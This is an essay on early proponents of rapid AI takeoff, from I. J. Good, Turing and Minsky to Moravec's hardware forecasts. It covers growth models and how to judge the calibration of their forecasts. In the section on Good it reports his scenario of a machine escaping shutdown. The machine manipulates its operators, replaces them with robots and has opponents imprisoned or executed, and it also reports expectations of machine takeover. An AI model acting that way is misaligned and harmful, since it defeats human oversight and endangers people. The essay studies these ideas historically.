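# Did the early proponents of rapid AI takeoff find it far-fetched, and how did their views change?

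## What rapid takeoff means, and how an author's belief in it can be tested

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the transition from AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff would take hours to months, and a gradual one would take years. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and he called the runaway growth that would follow an "intelligence explosion". The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence the "singularity". The mechanism behind both is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces AI, so that each gain helps to produce the next.

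For decades, few academics took up the subject. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) observed that Good's article had received little appreciation in its day and that most later discussion had taken place in internet forums, popular books and privately organised workshops. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) wrote that human-level AI had moved within a decade from "far-fetched speculation" to a concrete goal of many of the largest AI organisations. Whether the people who first proposed a rapid takeoff found it far-fetched themselves, and whether events have borne them out, depends on which claim each of them made.

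### Timeline, takeoff and local takeoff

An author who writes that superintelligence is coming fast may be giving a timeline, which is a date by which human-level AI will exist, such as 2040. The author may be making a claim about takeoff, which is how quickly AI far beyond human level will follow once human-level AI exists. Or the author may expect a local takeoff, in which one project or system pulls ahead of the rest of the world.

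Chalmers's argument separates when human-level AI will arrive from how quickly superintelligence will follow, so a person can believe in a rapid takeoff and still expect it to be far off. Its premises are that human-level AI will come "before long", that greater-than-human AI will follow "soon after", and that superintelligence will come "soon after" that. He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable for the second. In 2010 he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhere above one half.

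Writers have often conflated these claims. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "singularity" and noted that any of them might be local or global, fast or slow. In an essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that anyone who extends today's smooth hardware curves to 2099 assumes the pace of progress will stay the same after machines take over the research, whereas the intelligence explosion is the claim that it will not. On this view, confident predictions of dates conflict with a belief in explosive growth, at least for the period after human-level AI.

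Speed and locality are linked because a faster takeoff turns the same head start into a larger advantage. Suppose one project is three months ahead of a rival that follows the same path. If ability doubles every year, the leader's advantage is a factor of about 1.2. If ability doubles every week, the advantage is a factor of about 8,000, because three months contain thirteen doublings. But even a very fast takeoff need not be local, since the rival may copy, buy or steal what the leader has found, and a slow takeoff may be local if a single firm controls something the others need.

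Authors also differ on how quick a takeoff must be to count as "fast". *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that 53% of respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers thought it at least 50% likely that technological progress would become more than ten times faster over less than five years. Yudkowsky's sort of explosion would take far less time than that. Paul Christiano, the best-known advocate of gradual takeoff, defines slow takeoff by the growth of world output, not by the ability of any one system.

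A claim about takeoff is a conditional forecast of what happens if human-level AI arrives. It is false only if human-level AI arrives and the predicted growth doesn't follow. For example, Chalmers reads Good as expecting an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. None had been built by then, which counts against Good's timeline. But it is almost no evidence about how quickly such a machine would have designed a better one, because there was no such machine to observe.

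However, if an author based both the date and the speed on the same premise, such as that AI lacks only computing power, a missed date counts against that premise and so weakens support for the claim about speed. An author can also protect a conditional forecast indefinitely by making the definition of "human-level" stricter each time a machine meets it, so it matters how the author first described the condition.

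### The feedback argument

Write I for the ability of AI, and suppose that its rate of growth depends on its present level:

dI/dt = c·I^k

Here c sets the initial pace and k sets how strongly present ability feeds into further progress. Each doubling of I takes 2^(1−k) times as long as the one before it. If k is below 1, ability keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last because twice the ability yields less than twice the rate of progress. If k equals 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. If k is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by the same factor, so infinitely many fit into a finite time. The curve then reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

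Now let the first doubling take 12 months, and ask how long ten doublings take, which raise ability by a factor of about 1,000.

| Each doubling, compared with the last | k | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| half as long | 2 | about 2 years | about 17 hours |
| 10% shorter | 1.15 | about 6.5 years | 4.7 months |
| equally long | 1 | 10 years | 12 months |
| 10% longer | 0.86 | about 16 years | 28 months |

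Both upper rows have k above 1, and both curves mathematically reach infinity, but neither gives a takeoff of days. For ten doublings to fit into a month, even with each taking half as long as the last, the first would have to take about fifteen days. So an author who expects a takeoff of days needs a very short first doubling or a very large k, and showing that AI gets better at improving AI doesn't establish either. Human population growth also accelerated strongly, but over two millennia. According to figures in Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, the doubling that began in the year 0 took 1,100 years and the one that began in 1960 took 40.

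The length of a takeoff also depends on where we start measuring. In the top row of the table, the last five doublings together take about three weeks. Two people who agree on the whole curve could still call it a takeoff of two years or a takeoff of weeks, depending on whether they define "human-level" as the start of the curve or a point halfway up.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) derives k in the usual way from the economics of growth, with I as the efficiency of AI software and computing power held fixed. More efficient software allows more AI researchers to run on the same machines. Extra researchers help less than proportionally because they duplicate one another's work, an effect represented by the exponent λ, which is at most 1. Ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones are used up, which is represented by the exponent β. Then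 k = 1 + λ − β, so growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β. Much of the dispute about software-driven takeoff is over which is larger. Automating all AI research does not settle this, although *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that some writers have treated full automation as sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration.

The formula leaves out how long each trip round the loop takes. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated the importance of this time with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Its k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to (not the exponent above), was 1.0006. The reaction doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came from slowly decaying fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.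 He then sorted views of AI in the same terms. A return below one gives a "fizzle". A return just above one gives "combustion", in which AI speeds up the world economy as a whole. An "explosion" needs a return far above one and quick reinvestment, and he pictured it happening inside a single system. His scale therefore mixes speed with locality, and he acknowledged that it combines several independent questions.

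Ord turned the point about loop time into a theorem. AI improves in steps, since each new system has to be designed, trained and tested. If no step can ever take less than some minimum time, ability cannot reach infinity at any finite date, however large each step is. Growth may still be faster than exponential for a while. If each step multiplies ability by a fixed factor, growth settles into an exponential at the pace of the shortest possible step, and later flattens. Rewriting the software around a finished model can take seconds, developing better training methods takes months, and developing a successor to the present way of printing chips would take decades. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* likewise gives the software loop the shortest lags and chip production the longest.

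People disagree about whether such delays would limit the speed of a takeoff. Sandberg once listed possible main limits, including investment, experiments, the complexity of software and the speed of light. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), argued in reply that none of them was likely to matter much.

Nobody of note expects infinite ability. Sandberg and Genewein and colleagues both treat the formula as describing part of a curve that will eventually level off at some limit. Ability also has no natural unit, so the meaning of "a thousand times more able" depends on the scale used. Ord notes that chess programs improve roughly linearly on the usual rating scale but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. He concludes that measurements over a short period are weak evidence about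 whether an explosion is under way and can neither confirm it nor rule it out, which matters for any judgement made before the event.

### What an author may believe about a strange idea

A proponent of rapid takeoff may think the idea far-fetched and offer it as play or provocation. He may think it likely but know that it sounds far-fetched. He may think it unlikely but so important that someone should work on it, or he may be certain of it. His attitude can also differ from claim to claim. When Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, he was stating what would happen if an ultraintelligent machine existed, which leaves open how sure he was that anyone would build one.

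The best evidence of an author's belief is a probability written down at the time. For example, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that AI has fully automated AI research. Its forum summary then gives a probability of about 60% that more than three years of progress would happen in under one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. These estimates express qualified belief in a considerable speed-up and real doubt about an extreme one. In a longer extract, the authors add that they put little faith in the specific numbers. Early authors seldom left estimates this exact.

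Hedges are harder to interpret, because a writer may hedge out of doubt or out of politeness to a sceptical audience. Chalmers argued that if there is "even a small chance" of a singularity, we would do well to think about it. This doesn't show that he thought the chance was small, since the argument works at any probability above a negligible one. In the same paper, he gives better than even odds of human-level AI within the century and says the argument for what follows should be taken seriously. Ord states his view more plainly in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026. He thinks self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion but still finds one credible, which is close to "unlikely but important".

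Where an idea was published mostly reflects how others received it. An author who fully believes the idea may publish it in a magazine or on his own website because no journal will accept it, and Chalmers suspected that the subject's speculative flavour had put academics off. The venue is better evidence of belief when the author could choose it, because a professor who puts the idea in a scholarly paper under his own name risks his reputation more than a novelist does.

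Accepting a bet is good evidence of belief, and better evidence than a remark, because the bettor can lose money. But someone who expects a takeoff to kill him, or to make money worthless, gains nothing from winning, so he may refuse odds that his beliefs would otherwise favour. A refusal to bet is therefore poor evidence of insincerity.

Choosing to work on the problem is an even greater commitment, and an author who spends twenty years on it takes it seriously. But their career doesn't show whether they thought takeoff was likely or only important, since either is reason enough to work on it, and after twenty years they have a personal stake in the idea being true. For all these kinds of evidence, a document from the year in question is more reliable than a recollection, because people tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were.

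### Calibration

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often such events occur. If he is well calibrated, about seventy in a hundred of the events he gives 70% will happen. One forecast cannot establish this, because even a well-calibrated forecaster will see events he gives 70% fail to happen about three times in ten. A single outcome can prove him wrong only if he claimed certainty. Ten forecasts do not help much either. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of ten unrelated events, the chance that between five and nine of them happen is more than 90%. Calibration is even harder to test for takeoff, which will happen at most once.

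Comparing two forecasters is easier than grading one, provided that both gave probabilities for the same question in advance. We compare the probability each gave to what happened. Suppose A gave 90% to human-level AI by a certain year, B gave 20%, and the year ends without it. A had given that outcome 10% and B 80%, so the result favours B's view over A's by eight to one. If A had said 100%, he would have given the actual outcome no chance, and no later success on other questions could make up for it on this measure. When the questions are independent, the ratios multiply. Ten forecasts that all rest on one hunch about computer hardware are not independent, and should count for little more than one.

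Most of the dates at issue have not yet passed, and for these the method gives weaker results. Suppose A had given human-level AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2026, and B had given it 10%. A then gave a 60% chance to its not arriving, and B 90%, so its absence favours B by 1.5 to 1. This is weak evidence, even if A's median date sounds much bolder than B's. Quoting only the median hides this. In the same interview, Ord lists discarding the error bars as a mistake, along with using the same words to forecast different things.

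The central claim about takeoff is a conditional forecast about what happens once human-level AI exists. Nobody can test it directly before then, and if human-level AI never arrives, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong. In the meantime, one can check the dates an author predicted and any developments the author expected along the way. For example, Hastings-Woodhouse reports that Christiano thinks AI is more likely to become gradually more useful for AI research than to undergo runaway improvement, and observers can check for that gradual increase as it happens.

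## I. J. Good and the first AI researchers, 1951–1998

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that once machine thinking had begun, it would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect the machines to take control. lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas posted on the forum LessWrong, traces the idea that machines would move rapidly from intelligence to takeover to this remark. Turing called the piece "Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory", so he evidently expected resistance. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes a less definite warning Turing gave the same year. In it, Turing said that a machine that could think "might" do so more intelligently than people, and that even if people kept it subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel "greatly humbled"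 as a species.

Turing was thinking of machines that improve by learning. Two years earlier, John von Neumann had lectured on automata that build other automata. He argued that an automaton below a critical level of complexity can only make simpler ones, while one above it may make something more complex than itself, and that this process can become "explosive". He did not mention intelligence in this passage. I. J. Good joined the two ideas by proposing an intelligent machine that designs a more intelligent one. Good had worked with Turing on German codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and according to Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, they discussed intelligent machines there.

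### From a lizard to a baby Newton

In December 1958 Good lectured at an IBM laboratory on the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's design for a network of artificial neurons that learns to classify images. The printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959), is cautious about the device. Good had heard that Rosenblatt considered his own latest mathematics incorrect, and as far as he knew nobody had properly reported the experiments. He was much bolder about the long run. He wrote that once someone had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it could go to work on a better one, an "explosion" would "clearly occur", and people would no longer need to work. Muehlhauser, who also wrote the LessWrong timeline, quotes this prediction in a study of past AI forecasts (Muehlhauser 2016).

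Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good described how such a machine might be built. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about the last million involved anything in human form. Good concluded that most of the difficulty comes early, and that the main problem is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought the lizard was handicapped by its small brain, and that anyone who could build a machine with its intelligence could probably build one with a baby's at many times the expense. A "baby Newton" or better would cost only a small percentage more. People would then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an explosive development in science, and that human scientists might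 have to take a secondary role.

The argument assumes that going from a lizard to a baby multiplies the cost many times over, while going from an ordinary baby to a Newton adds only a few per cent. If that is right, a project that reaches human level is already close to genius level and could get there soon after.

Good did not say how fast the explosion itself would be. In a note he defined "explosive" as far faster than anything before in any science, and he expected medicine and information retrieval to make "giant strides every month". In terms of the previous section's growth formula, he claimed that ability contributes to its own growth, but he did not estimate k or the length of the first doubling. What he wrote is consistent with a takeoff of either a month or ten years.

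Good considered some objections. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself, for instance by growing larger. He also wondered whether a brain above a certain size might have organisational problems it could not overcome and become "mentally unbalanced", just as a business or a country can be too large. That would explain why people are not much cleverer than they are, but he preferred other explanations, such as that a larger head would make the body top-heavy. In another note, he passed on R. A. Fairthorne's warning that experiments on small artificial networks may mislead people about large ones.

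In a bracketed comment at the end of the essay, Alan Mayne, the book's associate editor, raised a different objection, that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. His example, psychical research, now seems odd, but his general point was sound. The exponent β in Toby Ord's model represents much the same difficulty.

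Good (1965) gave the best-known version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens by declaring that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He wrote that it would set off an intelligence explosion and be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

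Much of Good's confidence comes from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, since a machine that outdoes every human at everything intellectual must also outdo them at designing machines. This gives us one better machine, but it does not show that the next improvement will come sooner or be larger than the last.

In the same paper, Good answered B. V. Bowden, a computer pioneer who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if one could be built, an ultraintelligent machine could be built for double the cost. He wrote that Bowden's remark showed that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

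Good gave no calculation for the factor of two. It depends on intelligence rising steeply with the size of the machine, which is doubtful given an estimate he cited elsewhere in his paper that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a human. "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" he joked. If they are not, extra neurons are not enough by themselves, and the doubled budget would also have to pay for better organisation.

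### The dates

Good gave four forecasts in eleven years.

| Year | What Good wrote | Date implied | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ | 1979 (about 1972 to 1989) | 20 |
| 1962 | "my guess" | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | more probable than not within the twentieth century | by the end of 2000 | at most about 35 |
| 1970 | "c. 1994 ± 10" | 1994 (1984 to 2004) | 24 |

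The 1965 entry only sets a limit on his central estimate. The other three place the event between 16 and 24 years ahead. Good's date moved sixteen years later between 1962 and 1970, so he thought the machine was further off in 1970 than he had in 1962. His estimate may have started to slip earlier than the table suggests. In the 1965 paper he expected that by about 1980 the feats of people working closely with machines would encourage large grants for further development, which is hard to reconcile with an ultraintelligent machine in 1978.

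Good's forecasts were about slightly different events. In 1959 he predicted when "a really useful artificial brain" would arrive, in 1962 when the intelligence explosion and its consequences would come, and afterwards when the ultraintelligent machine would be built. He probably saw little difference between these dates, since he believed a superhuman machine would cost only modestly more than a human-level one.

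The 1959 forecast, which Muehlhauser quotes in full, is also weaker than it looks because it is conditional. Good predicted a useful artificial brain in 20 years, give or take a factor of 1½, "if it is done during the next 100 years". He called success within those 100 years "odds on", meaning more likely than not. If he meant 60%, and his range covered 90% of the cases in which somebody succeeded in that time, he gave only a 54% chance to a useful artificial brain appearing between 1972 and 1989. Its failure to appear by then would not seriously discredit the forecast, and the hundred-year part remains open until 2059.

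No ultraintelligent machine appeared by 1978, by the end of the century or by 2004, so the later forecasts did badly. The 1970 range is the clearest miss, though Good didn't say how much probability he put inside it. These failures count mainly against the first part of his argument, that machines could easily reach a lizard's intelligence and that going further was mostly a matter of expense, and much less against his claim about takeoff.

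Good's cost estimates also varied widely. In 1962 he guessed about $500 million, within a factor of ten either way, and attributed the high cost to the human cortex's ten billion neurons. That comes to about five cents per neuron. In 1965 he estimated that simulating a whole brain would cost ten dollars per neuron, or a hundred billion dollars. The later estimate was a different calculation because it assumed a full simulation, but such a large gap between figures for roughly the same achievement shows how little evidence he had.

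Good was more accurate about what the machine would be like. He expected it to contain a very large artificial neural network working in parallel, to have high linguistic ability and to learn partly through positive and negative reinforcement. Barrat comments that Good was more right about neural networks than he knew. His description fits the leading AI systems of 2026, except for his suggestion that the artificial neurons might communicate by microminiature radio transmitters.

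### Whether Good thought it far-fetched

The 1962 essay appeared in *The Scientist Speculates* (Good, Mayne and Maynard Smith, 1962), a collection of what its subtitle calls "partly-baked ideas". Good explained that such an idea might be a speculation, a new question or a stimulating analogy, and that its "bakedness" was always less than one and could be negative. He thought it often better to be stimulating and wrong than boring and right. The book includes a method for encouraging clairvoyance in rats and a discussion of whether wishing can affect the weather, but also the physicist Eugene Wigner on the mind–body question and the mathematician George Polya on teaching. Even so, another eminent contributor, the mathematician J. E. Littlewood, admitted that he had had doubts about committing himself to his own pieces.

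Parts of Good's essay are very playful, and the book's title alone might suggest that he was half joking. He wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one, he wrote, the two machines would meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and presumably decide to join together: "Oracles of the world unite!"

But Good was more confident in some of these claims than in others. He thought an explosion was unquestionable once the machine existed, but he acknowledged that his expectations might be wrong. He said machines might have a ceiling, and people might have to be satisfied with ones that were merely "fantastically useful" for retrieving information and similar work. In that case, the main hope of an explosive development would lie in specially bred men and women. He thought it "odds on", or more likely than not, that no such ceiling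 existed. He offered the date of 1978 as a guess, "for what it is worth".

By 1965 Good had concluded that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the century and that it would lead to an intelligence explosion. The estimate covers both events, so he was giving better than even odds to a takeoff by 2000. He granted that his remarks about the machines' effects on society "might appear fanciful to some readers", but to him they seemed "very real and urgent". He made no apology for speculating, since he thought a new endeavour needs speculation most at the start. He also found it curious that people so seldom made the point about the explosion outside science fiction.

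On this evidence, Good did not think rapid takeoff was far-fetched, but he knew, with reason, that it would sound far-fetched to others. In the 1962 essay he recalled that when the first flexible electronic computers were being built, most scientists had denied that intelligent machines were feasible. A favourite cliché at meetings was that a computer will do only what its programmers tell it to, except when it goes wrong.

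In a note to his sentence about an explosive development in science, Good cited his IBM report and a page in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* for 1951. The 1951 reference dates the idea to the year of Turing's warning, eleven years before the anthology. We can't tell from the reference how confidently anyone had stated the idea in 1951, or how much of the later argument was already in place.

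The note also complicates a popular account of where the idea came from. Good had lectured to IBM on perceptrons in 1958, and the explosion is already in the report of 1959, whereas Barrat suggests that Good arrived at it after IBM asked him to evaluate the perceptron in 1960. Barrat also connects the idea with the dangers of the 1960s, including the Cuban missile crisis and the assassination of President Kennedy, but Good finished the first draft of the 1965 paper in April 1963, seven months before Kennedy's death. The Cold War may well explain why Good thought human survival depended on the machine, but it cannot explain how he first came to think that a machine might set off an explosion.

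### From "survival" to "extinction"

Good saw from the start that the machines might be a disaster. In 1959, as lukeprog quotes him, he wrote that they might bring Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. In 1965 he tried to estimate the value of an ultraintelligent machine. His unit was the "keynes", the value to the world of the economist J. M. Keynes, which someone had put at £100 billion or more. He decided that the machine might be worth a million keynes, "although the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative.

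In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good proposed that someone start an association to deal with the dangers, and he hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. He argued that even if the chance of having the machine soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous that it was not too early to consider it. He was addressing readers who thought the chance small, not expressing a loss of confidence, since the same article contains his forecast that the machine would arrive in 1994, give or take ten years.

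Good also explained why turning off the power, which Turing had mentioned in 1951, might not work. The machine could recommend older men as its operators, since they would not worry about losing their jobs, and see that they were well paid. Then it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people would have to watch the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians. In 1982 he added that designing an ethical machine seemed to require solving problems that philosophers had not solved, and that people might have to build the ultraintelligent machine first and ask it for the answers.

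Good's last known statement on the subject is a biography he wrote in the third person in 1998, when he was 82. The IEEE Computer Society was giving him its Computer Pioneer Award, and the organisers had asked for one. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, but Barrat later obtained a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant. In it Good recalled the opening sentence of the 1965 paper and wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He also thought that "we are lemmings" and that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

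Good had changed his mind about the outcome, but he still expected machines to become capable enough to take over, and he withdrew nothing he had said about how they would get there. If anything, the 1998 note is evidence that he still believed in the mechanism twenty years after 1978, the date he had guessed. He had also reversed his opinion of international rivalry. In 1962 he imagined the American and Russian machines merging and bringing about world government, but by 1998 he saw rivalry between nations as the reason nobody could stop.

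It is harder to tell how far Good's view had changed. He had always considered extermination possible, and he wrote "suspects", so he may have come to think it more likely than not. He gave no probability or new date in the passage. Meanwhile, Vernor Vinge had brought Good's 1965 argument to a wider audience.

### Simon, Minsky and their colleagues

The founders of AI research were roughly as optimistic as Good about when machines would match people. But few of them predicted in print, as he did, that an intelligence explosion would follow.

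Herbert Simon, who had helped to write some of the first AI programs, told an audience in 1957 that there were already machines that think, learn and create. He expected that "in a visible future" they would be able to handle as wide a range of problems as people had applied their minds to. He also predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for one to beat the reigning champion in a match. In his most quoted forecast, he wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do".

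Simon wrote this while working out which jobs people would still have in 1980, as the surrounding passage, printed by Muehlhauser, shows. Taken alone, it sounds like a forecast of human-level AI by that year. He thought people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in work on rough ground, such as operating earth-moving equipment, in some problem-solving with no set procedure, and in face-to-face services. An economist can consistently hold that machines could do every job and that people would still do some of them more cheaply. This is much harder to believe if machines are redesigning themselves beyond human understanding. Simon apparently expected very capable machines and an ordinary labour market, with no takeoff.

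Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had closer ties to Good. He was an editorial consultant to *The Scientist Speculates*, and Good and colleagues credit him with suggesting that it be a book instead of a periodical. In 1961 Minsky wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime, and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. He was 33 and died in 2016, so the forecast, read literally, extended to that year. By 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines. In neither statement did he say how quickly machines would advance after matching human intelligence.

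In 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then begin to educate itself "with fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months, and a few months after that its powers would be "incalculable". According to Darrach, others in the field thought this timetable wishful and commonly gave fifteen years instead. Minsky denied making the statement. If genuine, it would be the clearest forecast of a fast takeoff by a leading AI researcher of the time, with both a date and a speed.

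There is good reason to doubt the quotation. Minsky vehemently denied it when he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal, according to the histories of AI that Muehlhauser consulted. In an interview published in 1997 he called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent much time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled Shakey's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot, which could barely get down a straight corridor, could travel about the moon for months without direction from the earth.

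Minsky's later account of what he had believed is weaker evidence than his denial. He said in the 1997 interview that he had gone along with a remark by John McCarthy, who founded the AI laboratory at Stanford, that an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years". The earliest use of that line by Minsky that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1981, and the earliest similar remark by McCarthy from 1977. By then the field had been through its first disappointments, and both men may have become more cautious. The 1970 quotation should therefore not count as Minsky's forecast, but it does show that a mass-circulation magazine could by then print the idea of a takeoff within months, whoever thought of it.

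Others had been cautious in print all along. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. He expected people and computers to work closely together in the meantime. He estimated that this cooperation would be in use for fifteen years but added that it might be "10 or 500".

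A 1972 survey gives a better idea of how typical the optimists were. Donald Michie, another consultant to Good's anthology, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computing systems would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of these, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50 (percentages are rounded). Good had predicted 1994, slightly later than the most optimistic group, so his timeline was bolder than most of the field's, but he was hardly alone. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. This question also didn't cover what they expected to happen afterward, and Simon's case shows that a researcher could expect human-level machines soon without expecting an explosion.

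The few writers who took up the larger idea treated it as a subject for politics or speculation about the future. In 1966 a writer named Cade argued that any nation led by a superior machine intelligence would quickly dominate the world, so sooner or later some nation would build one. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz repeated Good's opening sentence, raised the possibility that the machine would make people redundant, and doubted that a "merely intelligent man" could ever predict its effects.

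By then AI researchers were on the defensive. Drew McDermott, an AI scientist, wrote in 1976 that artificial intelligence had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery", and that many critics placed it over the border. He was writing about AI as a whole, not takeoff. But researchers who had to defend the claim that a program could be intelligent at all had little to gain from adding that it would soon design its own successors, so their silence about Good's argument is poor evidence of what they privately thought of it.

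## Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil: dates drawn from computer hardware

Hans Moravec, a student of John McCarthy's in the early 1970s, thought AI was progressing slowly because its computers were far too weak. The laboratory's mainframe could not do even simple stereo vision as fast as an eye, and it was much further from doing the work of a whole nervous system. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his view contradicted the orthodoxy of the time. McCarthy held that existing computers were sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

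If Moravec was right, one could forecast when human-level AI would arrive without knowing how to build it. The forecaster estimates how much computing the brain does, projects when falling prices will make a computer that powerful affordable, and assumes that the software will follow. Moravec, Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil all used versions of this method, but disagreed about what would happen after human-level AI arrived.

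### From a retina to a date

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by starting with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec concluded that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

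He then looked for the year in which that much computing power would cost $1,000. He thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available".

A computer that matches the brain would cost $1,000 after D × log₂(B/P) years, where B is the power needed to match the brain, P is the power that $1,000 buys at the start, and D is the number of years computers take to double in power at a given price. Moravec wrote that $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in 1990. He reported that power doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. With these figures, a computer that matches the brain would cost $1,000 in the following years.

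| Doubling time | If the brain needs 10 million MIPS | 100 million MIPS (Moravec's estimate) | 1 billion MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2013 | 2017 | 2020 |
| 18 months | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| 24 months | 2037 | 2043 | 2050 |

Moravec's answer was the 2020s, between the dates given by doubling times of 12 and 18 months. The forecast is much more sensitive to the pace of the computer industry than to a tenfold error in the brain estimate. Changing the doubling time from 12 months to 24 moves the date by 26 years. A tenfold error in the brain estimate adds or removes 3.3 doublings, or about three years at 12 months per doubling and nearly seven at 24.

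But the mistake could be larger than tenfold. By Moravec's figures, the brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons instead of volume would give 1 million MIPS, a hundred times less. His estimate also works out to just 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a real one. He was assuming very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Nobody had written such programs for most of the brain, so his hardware estimate relied on treating part of the software problem as already solved.

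Moravec expected the software to arrive because AI programs had improved in the past when researchers got more powerful computers. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI researchers were short of money and kept using machines of about 1 MIPS. After 1990 the power available to them doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive vehicles. Chess programs had improved throughout, because computer companies lent their best machines to run them. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS for chess, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the human brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply only a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, so he counted the closeness of their contest as support for his estimate. This is weak evidence, because he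 had no separate measurement of that fraction.

McCarthy had already objected to an earlier version of the argument. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), he wrote that current ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and that present computers could produce it if programmed well enough. He granted that the shortest path might well include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted. But he argued that if AI lacked only speed, researchers should have been able to demonstrate the solution in slow motion. Using Moravec's estimates, he calculated that the existing computer could fully process a large picture in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and that a newer one could do it in nine hours.

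Moravec (1976) gave a partial answer in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*. He argued that more computing power would let researchers try competing schemes and learn from the results, just as engineers learned most about wings once they had aeroplanes that flew. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. This is a better argument than the claim that AI lacks only speed, but it makes dates harder to calculate, because the amount of computing a brain does each second is a poor guide to how much researchers will use in searching for the right program.

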